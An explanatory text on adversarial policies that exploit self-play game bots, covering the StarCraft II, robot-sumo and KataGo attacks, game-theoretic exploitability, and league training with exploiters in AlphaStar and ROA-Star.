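The researchers attribute the difference to the rewards. During a match, both players earned points for killing enemies and gathering resources, as well as 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A plain attacker could score well by focusing on its own economy, much like plan A in the example above.

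An attacker trained only to minimise the victim's reward failed to win or draw a single match. In StarCraft II the players start in different corners of the map, so an attacker has to build an army before it can do any damage. If it neglects its own economy, the victim will have a stronger army by the time the attacker's army arrives.

The plain attack is stronger than the comparison of 98% with 31% suggests. In another experiment, the researchers removed all the points for kills and resources and rewarded only the result, which makes the game zero-sum. Both attacks then reached 98%. The version with subtraction still trained faster, needing about 0.8 million iterations instead of 1.6 million, because it could use the intermediate points.

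An attacker can choose its own training reward, so it doesn't have to be rewarded for gathering minerals. In a comment that remains in the supplement, a reviewer makes the related objection that the original attack was meant to hurt the victim, and that a fair comparison in StarCraft II would have trained it on the victim's reward. Gleave and colleagues had rewarded their attackers only for the result. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen reward can ruin an attack, and that subtracting the victim's reward is one way to avoid this. It doesn't show that plain PPO can't beat a StarCraft II bot.

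### Which StarCraft II bot lost

Xing and colleagues first presented this work at the Black Hat conference in August 2020, a year before the two papers came out. Their talk combined both ideas (reducing the victim's reward and disrupting its actions at critical moments) and included a video of the StarCraft II attack. The team also released its code and several adversarial bots.

Guo and colleagues trained their own StarCraft II victim bot because the only bots that came with the game followed hand-written rules. According to the paper's supplement, they trained two bots with PPO, using Tencent's tools, and made one of them the victim. It chose among 165 ready-made combinations of the game's basic commands. The slides link to the code for TStarBot1, a StarCraft II bot from Tencent, as an example of how to train one, but TStarBot1 was not the victim.

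The victim was a competent bot that won more than 94% of its matches against all seven levels of rule-based bot, but the supplement includes no matches against people. The experiment did not involve AlphaStar. The matches took place on a small map designed for training, because a full-size map would have needed too much computing power. Tencent's researchers had used more than 3,000 processors for about two days to train a bot on a real map.

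Penn State's press release, *IST researchers exploit vulnerabilities of AI-powered game bots*, says that the attacker learned to defeat "a world-class AI bot", but nothing in the supplement supports calling the bot world-class. The method is for two players, and the paper leaves games between teams to future work, so Dota 2 and seven-a-side football would both be outside its scope. The press release nevertheless quotes Xinyu Xing, one of the researchers, as saying that people could use the code to master "many — if not all — multi-party video games".

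The talk showed that the method can work within the rules and software of a commercial game. The researchers had built the victim themselves, so the talk did not reveal a flaw in anything a studio had sold.

Another reason to be cautious about the 98% is that the attacker may simply have been the better player. Guo and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, because the attacker still won most of its matches when the victim could not observe it, which would be surprising if it relied on confusing the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, the winning blocker lies on the floor, which is not good blocking. Testing the StarCraft II attacker against a range of unrelated bots would help distinguish a specific exploit from general skill.

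### What the attacker must be able to see

The basic attack by Gleave and colleagues requires the least of the attacker, who only has to observe the game as a player would, act in it and know whether they won.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the victim's reward at every step. They call this reasonable because rewards depend on the result and on statistics such as kills and resources, which they say players can always see. Those statistics are available in their software, but it is doubtful that they all are in a live match of StarCraft II, where a player can't see how much a distant opponent has gathered. A commercial bot's reward formula is also usually known only to its studio. A player who wanted to attack EA's goalkeeper, for instance, could see the saves but would have to guess how much the training had penalised jerky movement. An attacker can easily avoid these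 problems by using only wins and losses, but training will be slower.

The attack by Wu and colleagues requires the victim's observations and actions at every step. The researchers argue that the attacker can get this information because both players see the same environment. Both players do see the same environment in Pong and You Shall Not Pass, the two games they tested. In a game with hidden information, the attacker would have to estimate what the victim can see, which the researchers accept would make the attack harder.

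All of these attacks also need an enormous number of practice matches. The robot simulators run quickly, and many copies can run at once. EA's football game runs much more slowly, and 20 million steps on one development machine would take about 46 hours. A determined attacker could wait that long, but a customer has no development machine. They would need software that reads the game's screen or memory and presses the buttons, and it would probably have to play at normal speed. The operator of an online game could also notice an account that plays thousands of matches without a break. The studio has none of these problems, so for now the method suits testers better than cheaters.

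### Transfer from one victim to another

If an adversarial policy also works against bots it was not trained against, an attacker can train it against a convenient substitute and then use it on the real target. Guo and colleagues suggest this as a way round the hidden rewards, and they tested it in two ways.

In one test, the strongest attacker trained for each game played 100 matches against a different bot from the one it had trained against. The share of matches it did not lose fell only slightly in StarCraft II, from 98% to 92%, but fell from 91% to 70% in Kick and Defend and from 89% to 60% in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants it hardly changed, from 89% to 88%, as one would expect of a trick that works through the rules.

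Tricks that confuse a particular network seem to work less well against others, although 60% is still high for a blocker that doesn't stand up. The small drop in StarCraft II is again consistent with an attacker that was good at the game in general.

In the other test, the researchers trained attackers against mediocre bots, which they made by stopping self-play early. These bots won an average of only 18% of their matches against the well-trained victims. The attackers then played the well-trained victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from 93% to 77%, and in StarCraft II from 98% to 90%. This is worrying for a studio that releases a weaker version of its bot first, for example in a demo, because attackers could start practising on it before the full game is out.

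Both tests used substitutes that closely resembled the victims. The researchers say the bots in the transfer tests differed only in their training settings and starting conditions. A player who trains a substitute for a commercial bot would have to guess the network's design, the reward and the training method, and nobody knows how well an exploit would then transfer to the real bot. There is some reason to doubt that it would transfer well, because the attacks on Atari images transferred less well between training algorithms.

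### Later attacks

Bui and colleagues also subtracted the victim's reward, and they added a prediction of the victim's next action to the attacker's normal observation. The prediction comes from an imitator, a network that learns to act like the victim. Another network learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the real victim's, and the imitator learns to produce actions that this network misclassifies. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to hinder the attacker, so that it resembles a slightly stronger victim.

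They compared this enhanced attack with earlier ones on the same four robot games, over 1,000 matches each. The table gives the percentage of matches each attacker won, with the percentage it won or drew in brackets.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 67 (67) |
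| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The forecast helped most in Sumo Humans, where the attacker learned to balance on both knees and dodge the victim's charges. It made no real difference in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, every attack won less often than a normal opponent, and the two that subtract the victim's reward led to draws.

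Bui and colleagues also ran matches in which the attacker could not observe the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, the plain attack still won 48% of the time, down from 56%, and the attack by Guo and colleagues won 65%, down from 68%. Most of these attackers' success therefore comes from a routine that doesn't require seeing the victim. In a commercial game, such a routine would be an especially serious exploit, because a player could copy it from a video without any skill or software. The attackers in Sumo Humans depended much more on observing the victim. When they could not, the win rate of the attack by Guo and colleagues fell from 36% to 1%.

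Other researchers have let the attacker read the victim's internal state at every step, which makes it learn faster and end up stronger. Wu and colleagues found that the victim's real network was no better than an imitation, but they used the network only to calculate their disruption term and never gave the attacker the victim's internal state as an input. A player who managed to extract a bot's network from a console could run a copy alongside the game and try the stronger attack.

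*Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022) changes how the attacker explores by adding curiosity to its training, which in reinforcement learning usually means a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. An attacker rewarded only for winning tends to stick with the first trick that works. A novelty bonus might lead it to a trick like creep pulling, which works only after the player has repeated a seemingly pointless action several times.

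## Why strong self-play bots keep weaknesses

The runner that fell over in You Shall Not Pass had trained by self-play for hundreds of millions of steps, and it won about half its matches against a normal blocker. Game theory explains how a bot like this can do well on average and still lose badly to one particular opponent, and a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors can illustrate this.

### Best response, exploitability and equilibrium

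Suppose a bot plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An opponent who knows these habits can work out what each choice earns per round on average:

- always rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- always paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- always scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

Always playing paper is the best response to this bot, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. Exploitability is the amount by which a best response beats the value of the game, which is the average score when both sides play perfectly:

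exploitability(π) = max_σ V(σ, π) − v

Here π is the bot's policy, σ is any policy the opponent might use, V(σ, π) is the opponent's average score, and v is the value of the game for the opponent's side. The rules of rock-paper-scissors are the same for both players, so v is 0 and the bot's exploitability is 0.3.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. Wins and losses then balance out on average, whatever the opponent does, so exploitability is 0.

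Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, explain why a studio would want an equilibrium policy. In a two-player zero-sum game,

V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

where V is now the first player's score and the stars mark the equilibrium policies. The right-hand inequality means that no change of policy by the second player can push the first player's score below its equilibrium level. A studio that shipped π₁\* would therefore know the bot's worst average result before any attacker had tried it.

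Playing safe can mean winning less against a predictable opponent. Against someone who always plays scissors, the equilibrium bot only breaks even, while the exploitable bot above earns 0.2 a round.

### What ratings and self-play scores leave out

The exploitable bot also breaks even against its own copy. The copy plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20% of the time, so its average score is

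0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0

According to *PATROL*, by Guo and colleagues, self-play training typically stops when both sides win about 50% of the time. Any bot gets this result against a copy of itself in a game that treats both sides alike, because neither copy has an advantage. Even a bot that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against itself, although its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A developer therefore can't tell from the 50% figure how the bot would do against opponents who play differently.

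A high rating can also hide a weakness. In a crowd where 90% of players always choose scissors and 10% always choose paper, the exploitable bot averages 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15 points a round. It would rank above the equilibrium bot, which averages 0, even though it loses an average of 0.3 points a round to one player in ten. Ratings and win rates weight opponents by how often they turn up, while exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against the bot. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate in the Arena is also an average over the opponents who turned up.

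In rock-paper-scissors, finding the best response means checking three options. In a large game nobody can check every policy, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a bot is. That bound can still prove that two policies are not in equilibrium. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker won 47% of the time against the runner. If the two had been in equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more against that runner, but the adversarial blocker won 86%. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker might exist.

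### Non-transitivity

A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that each one beats everyone ranked below. It is non-transitive if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with paper, rock and scissors.

Non-transitivity can make self-play cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a bot starts out mostly playing rock and trains only against its latest copy. It learns to play paper, then scissors to beat the paper version, then rock again. The fourth version is no better than the first, even though training seems to make steady progress because each version beats the one before it.

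Developers often reduce this problem by also training a bot against its older versions, and the robot victims were trained this way. Some theoretical support comes from fictitious play, an idealised relative of self-play in which each player responds to the average of everything the other has played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, those averages converge to an equilibrium. But the proof assumes exact best responses, and a neural network trained with PPO finds only approximate ones. The current version also developed from the older ones, so they may all have failed to discover the same tactic.

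Training can also get stuck at a local equilibrium, where small changes to either policy don't help but a very different policy would. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work on bots stuck there, because the attacker starts from a random network and not from a policy close to the victim's. League training, which AlphaStar used, adds exploiters to the population to try to provide such opponents during training.

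A game can have a broad ranking by skill, as in football, where professionals reliably beat amateurs, and still contain cycles. A clumsy opponent that loses to almost everyone may beat one strong bot, usually because that bot has never faced such play.

### Unfamiliar states

A network learns from the situations that arise in training. In self-play, both sides share the same habits, so a situation that neither would create rarely arises. Crouching in Super Smash Bros. and creep pulling in Dota 2 worked against bots that had never encountered them in training. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) found weaknesses in a pre-trained football bot by systematically varying the situation on the pitch.

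These examples suggest that unfamiliar states cause the failures but don't show what goes wrong inside the bot. Gleave and colleagues ran three tests on the robot games to find out.

#### Hiding the opponent

The researchers first blinded the victim to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. They did not change the rest of the observation or the network. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

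| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Losing sight of the opponent makes the runner do worse against a normal blocker, but lets it nearly always beat the adversarial blocker, to which it otherwise nearly always loses.

The adversarial blocker therefore wins almost entirely by changing what the runner observes. If it were physically in the way or good at blocking, blinding the runner would not help. The result is also a form of non-transitivity, because which of the two runners does better depends on the blocker they face. The other games showed a similar but less clear pattern.

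The blinded runner loses 78% of its matches to an ordinary blocker, so blinding isn't a practical repair, but the test shows that information can harm a learned bot. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But a trained network may have learned to rely on the opponent's position in a way that works only for the positions it met in training.

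#### Measuring the network's activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an observation. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 of them at each step while a victim played various opponents. They fitted a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions to the activations from matches against one normal opponent, and used it to estimate how likely the activations from other matches were.

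The adversarial policy produced the least likely activations. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations almost as likely as those from new matches against the original opponent. In a two-dimensional map of the activations in Kick and Defend, the adversarial matches were clearly separate from the rest and more widely spread.

This supports the idea that the attacker puts the victim in unfamiliar situations, but unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because an opponent that moved at random produced activations nearly as unlikely and almost never beat the runner. The measure is also limited, since unseen normal opponents in Sumo Humans looked as unusual as the random one.

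#### Varying how much the victim observes

The researchers also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the victim's observation. They compared the two sumo games. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, while a four-legged opponent's take up 15. The attack did much worse in the four-legged game, as they had predicted.

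This is the weakest of the three tests because a four-legged robot is harder to topple than a humanoid, so stability changed along with the number of observed joints. A cleaner experiment would keep the humanoids and hide some of their joints. If the idea is right, it matters for bots that observe a lot about opposing players, such as EA's goalkeeper, but nobody has published a test of it on such bots.

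### Go as a test of skill

The robot victims played below human level, so one could argue that they were exploitable because they weren't very good. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) similarly argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. If so, a bot should lose most weaknesses of this kind once it is good enough.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls the larger area wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

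KataGo learned by self-play over about 57 million games. Those games cover a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the network has to generalise from what it has seen. Its two main outputs are a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo uses both to explore likely continuations, adding one position at a time. Each added position is called a visit, and more visits make its play stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

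#### How the attack works

As in the robot games, the attacker trained against a frozen victim. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker using KataGo's own training method with three main changes.

1. The attacker learns only from its own moves. In self-play the network learns from both sides, but here that would teach it to imitate KataGo.
2. The attacker's search uses the real victim. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would. The attacker instead asks KataGo's network what it would play in each imagined position.
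3. The victim gets stronger in stages. A random network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so training began with an early, weak version and moved to the next one when the attacker won more than half its games. Later stages gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

For the second change, the attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position it chooses. This is more than black-box access, although the attacker never sees the network's weights. Anyone can run KataGo this way because it is free to download.

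The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost every game. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness that also worked on the unpatched version. The table gives the second attacker's results against the unpatched version, using only 600 visits per move throughout.

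| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Training the attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

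#### The cyclic-group weakness

The attacker wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. It starts by playing badly. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the attacker began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly built a second ring around the first.

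KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge whether looped groups are safe. Such groups are normally very rare, which fits the explanation that bots fail in unfamiliar states. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the loop. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. This shows roughly where the network starts to treat loops differently, but it doesn't explain why the network misjudges them.

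Looking further ahead helps, but only up to a point. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

#### A novice beats the attacker

The StarCraft II attacker may simply have been the better player, but the Go attacker was clearly weaker than KataGo, the bot it beat. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the Go attacker comfortably. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

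However, the attacker's search wrongly assumed that its human opponent would play like KataGo, as the project's web page *Human games* also mentions. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct assumption would have made much difference, because the attacker also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

Stronger victims were not always harder to beat. Partway through training, the attacker was using a related trick to beat strong versions of KataGo that played without search, while its win rate against a much weaker early version was falling. The researchers hypothesize that the weak version, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and that some of these happened to save the threatened group.

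#### People copy the exploit

One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo run independently of the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a win impossible. Others have since used the method to beat several other top Go programs.

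The trained attacker transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People probably did better because they understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to each opponent. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the weakness before the trained attacker did. Anyone with enough skill at Go could then exploit it.

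#### Is self-play to blame?

Since different Go programs share the weakness, something they have in common probably causes it. One possible cause was their use of convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore miss the shape of a large loop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker adapted to the new program beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing looped groups.

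Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form loops. However, they can't rule out a more general fault in deep learning, and nobody has trained an equally strong Go program without self-play for comparison. Adding looped positions to KataGo's training has not fixed the weakness, since newly trained attackers still beat it.

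### What carries over to video games

KataGo is good evidence that making a bot strong doesn't make it safe. The same should hold for video games, where bots also train by self-play and most are far weaker relative to people than KataGo is. The way the exploit spread also shows why a studio can't assume that an attack which took years of computing to discover can be used only by people with that much hardware. Players may be able to copy it from a recording.

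The biggest difference is that KataGo can search thousands of positions before it moves, while most learned video-game bots, including EA's goalkeeper, take each action straight from the network. The closest comparison for these bots is KataGo without search, which did much worse against attacks. The early-passing trick won 99.9% of games against this version after about 20 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The trick failed completely once KataGo used 32 search visits per move.

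Even crude play worked against KataGo without search. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, and an older version of KataGo lost every game to a script that played random legal moves. Neither script did well once KataGo used four visits. In Go, a little search hides serious faults in the network, but a bot that has no time to search lacks that protection.

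Other parts of the attack are harder to reproduce in a video game. The attacker's search requires exact rules, a way to try out any position and access to the victim's network. A commercial football or shooting game rarely offers an outsider any of these, so the attacker would have to use slower trial and error. The attack on KataGo took about a million games, which at ten minutes a match would take 19 years of non-stop play on one console.

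A human Go player also has time to think and can place a stone exactly where they intend. An exploit in a fighting game might need timing that no person can manage, or depend on an exact position hard to reproduce. But some exploits, such as creep pulling, need very little precision.

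## How AlphaStar's league trains against exploitation

In self-play, a bot only practises against opponents that share its habits. When training AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, DeepMind added exploiters, which are adversarial policies that the developer trains to expose other bots' flaws rather than beat every opponent. DeepMind compares them to the friends a human player trains with, and calls the whole population of bots the league.

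*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of AlphaStar that played on the European ladder. This version could play all three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, with a separate network for each.

### Learning from human games

A game of StarCraft II takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and at each step the bot has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices. Trial and error rarely leads to a new strategy in a space that large. Suppose a bot has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units long before it could learn to use aircraft well.

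Each network began by imitating people. The researchers trained it to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks ranked above 84% of human players on the ladder.

The network also received a summary of the strategy in each recorded game, consisting of the first 20 buildings and units and a tally of what appeared over the whole game. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. In some matches, the bots DeepMind meant to field also received a summary from a random human game and earned extra reward for following it. Training penalized every bot when its choices drifted from the imitator's. These measures kept many human strategies in use, while plain reinforcement learning would have concentrated on whichever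 were easiest to improve.

Human data greatly improved performance. In a smaller test, a bot trained without any was rated 149 on DeepMind's internal scale, below the game's own "very easy" bot at 418. A bot trained with imitation, the penalty and the summaries was rated 1,540.

### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents trained at once, four for each race. From time to time, each added a frozen copy of itself to the league. The three types of agent differed only in which opponents they played, when they added a copy and whether they started over.

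| Type | Number | Opponents | Adds a frozen copy | Resets to the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen copies (50%), main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents and their frozen copies | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
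| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen copies | After beating every copy in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents are the product. They never reset, because they have to accumulate answers to everything the league has found.

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. Just after a reset, it would lose almost every game to them and learn little, so while its chance of winning is below 20%, it also practises against their older copies. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat, since the main agents may all share a weakness. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so league exploiters can commit to a plan that would fail against a prepared opponent.

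Suppose the main agents defend badly against early aircraft. A main exploiter that starts out playing like a person may try aircraft, win more often and refine the attack until its win rate passes 70% or it runs out of time. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the exploiter returns to its original human-like play so it can look for another weakness. The main agents keep playing the copy until they can beat it.

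Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, and played 16,000 games at a time. Training all 12 would take a single chip about 46 years, not counting the work of the ordinary processors that ran the games. The league ended with almost 900 frozen players.

### Choosing opponents by difficulty

With hundreds of frozen players available, picking one at random would waste most games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's league uses prioritized fictitious self-play, which makes an opponent more likely to appear the more often it wins. If the learning agent beats opponent B with probability x_B, the chance of meeting B is

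P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. A larger p concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats has x = 1 and a weight of 0, so it never appears.

The table gives a worked example for a league of three opponents, with p = 2. It also includes an alternative weight, x(1 − x), which favours opponents close to the agent's own level.

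| Agent's chance of winning | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the alternative, because an agent that loses nearly every game gets few examples of what works.

The rule makes the biggest difference when few opponents use an exploit. In a league of 900 players, for example, a main agent might win 95% of its games against 899 of them but only 10% against one exploiter. If it chose opponents at random, it would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games, and losing to it would barely affect the agent's overall win rate. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the others' weights add up to about 2.25, so the exploiter is the opponent in about 26% of the games chosen by this rule. As the main agent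 learns to beat the exploiter, that share falls and more games go to other opponents it struggles against.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a rough way to maximise the agent's worst result instead of its average result. A developer worried about exploitability wants this, but the result is only the worst against opponents already in the league.

### What exploiters added in DeepMind's tests

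To measure what each part contributed, the researchers ran smaller leagues with one race on one map for 10 billion steps, about 5% of a main agent's full training.

| League | Main agent's rating | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, the 284-point gap between the top and bottom rows means the higher-rated side wins about two games in three. The last column measures exploitability more directly. It gives the expected result when two rival leagues each choose the best possible mix of their players. A league scores badly if its rival can find a mix that beats every player it has.

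Another test left out the exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a half-and-half mixture of self-play and prioritized past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. A developer looking only at the rating would have missed that pure self-play kept forgetting how to beat older versions of itself.

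The researchers also tested the full league's main agents against 17 hand-picked strategies that they had kept out of the league. These included early flying units and a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base at the start of the game. The researchers trained a bot to follow each strategy, without exploiters. As the main agents trained, they beat a growing share of these bots.

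The league still contained rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beats the next, but nearly all of them involved an exploiter. In Protoss games, counting only cycles where each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, the researchers found about 3 million with at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. This suggests that the main agents were mostly improving rather than cycling.

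These are good results for league training, but DeepMind trained all the opponents. Even the bots kept out of the league shared AlphaStar's network design and, like AlphaStar, were first trained on human games.

### The 2019 ladder

On the ladder, AlphaStar's final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss (rating 6,275), 18 of 30 as Terran (6,048) and 18 of 30 as Zerg (5,835). These ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

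The researchers designed this test to measure strength. They spread the final games over several anonymous accounts so that opponents would not recognize AlphaStar, after players had identified it despite its anonymity in an earlier round. They state that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Players of a commercial game, by contrast, often know they are facing a bot and can play it as many times as they like.

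Even so, some Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, according to Tencent researchers who later studied the published recordings. They blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building.

DeepMind had included a cannon rush in its own test. Testing against an opponent that follows the right plan is evidently not enough if a person can carry out that plan better or adapt it during the game. Komincz, the professional who beat the January prototype, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

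### What exploiters can miss

An exploiter finds only the exploits it happens to learn within its training budget. AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for at most 4 billion steps before a reset, so an exploit that takes longer to learn would probably never enter the league.

Starting from human play also narrows the search for attacks. Exploiters begin by imitating human players and are penalized for straying from that style, which makes them more likely to find the attacks that people would try. It should also make them less likely to find something as strange as the blocker that won by lying on the floor. This mostly suits a game studio, but a player who searches for attacks with their own software would not face the same penalty.

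The league can also miss weaknesses that appear late in training. The main agent keeps changing until the last day, and fixing one weakness may create another that no exploiter has time to find. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a league-trained agent for the fighting game Street Fighter still did very badly against a newly trained exploiter.

Exploiters may also get worse at finding weaknesses as the main agents improve. Vinyals and colleagues found that the main exploiters' performance fell during training, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But performance would also fall if the main agents still had weaknesses that the exploiters could no longer find. The losses to cannon rushes suggest that this explains at least part of the decline.

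*TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power, shows how much the length of an exploiter's training matters. Training exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar did took more than 10 days per period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. The researchers designed new kinds of exploiter in response, including one that keeps adding opponents about as strong as the main agent.

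### ROA-Star

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, the Tencent researchers who had studied AlphaStar's recordings, rebuilt its league and again found that the exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they attribute this to the exploiters' free search among all strategies, which gives them little chance of finding the few that still work. To try to fix this, their system, ROA-Star, assigns most exploiters a particular strategy to work on, from a set of 193 that the researchers extracted from human games.

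In half of their training runs, the exploiters use strategies that the main agent has barely explored because it has trouble carrying them out, and they look for weaknesses in its overall plan. In another 30%, they start from a copy of the main agent and refine the details of combat to try to beat it using strategies it already wins with. In the remaining 20%, they search freely, as in AlphaStar.

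ROA-Star replaced AlphaStar's reward to get exploiters to follow unfamiliar plans. The old reward measured how closely the list of things built matched the target list, so an agent could score well by building the common units and skipping the crucial one. ROA-Star rewards each correct item in order and gives nothing after the first mistake. On six rarely used strategies, exploiters with the old reward never completed the list, while those with the new one built the last item correctly between 50% and 80% of the time once the earlier items were in place.

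ROA-Star's agents also learn to guess what the opponent is building out of sight, and they earn a reward when scouting improves the guess. This addresses the weakness that cannon rushes exposed.

After five days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar's lowest win rate against any of the other versions' main agents was 6%. The lowest win rate rose to 21% with only the new exploiters added, 19% with only prediction and scouting, and 50% with both. After ten days, the researchers tested both systems against every player from both leagues.

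| System | Average win rate | Win rate against worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

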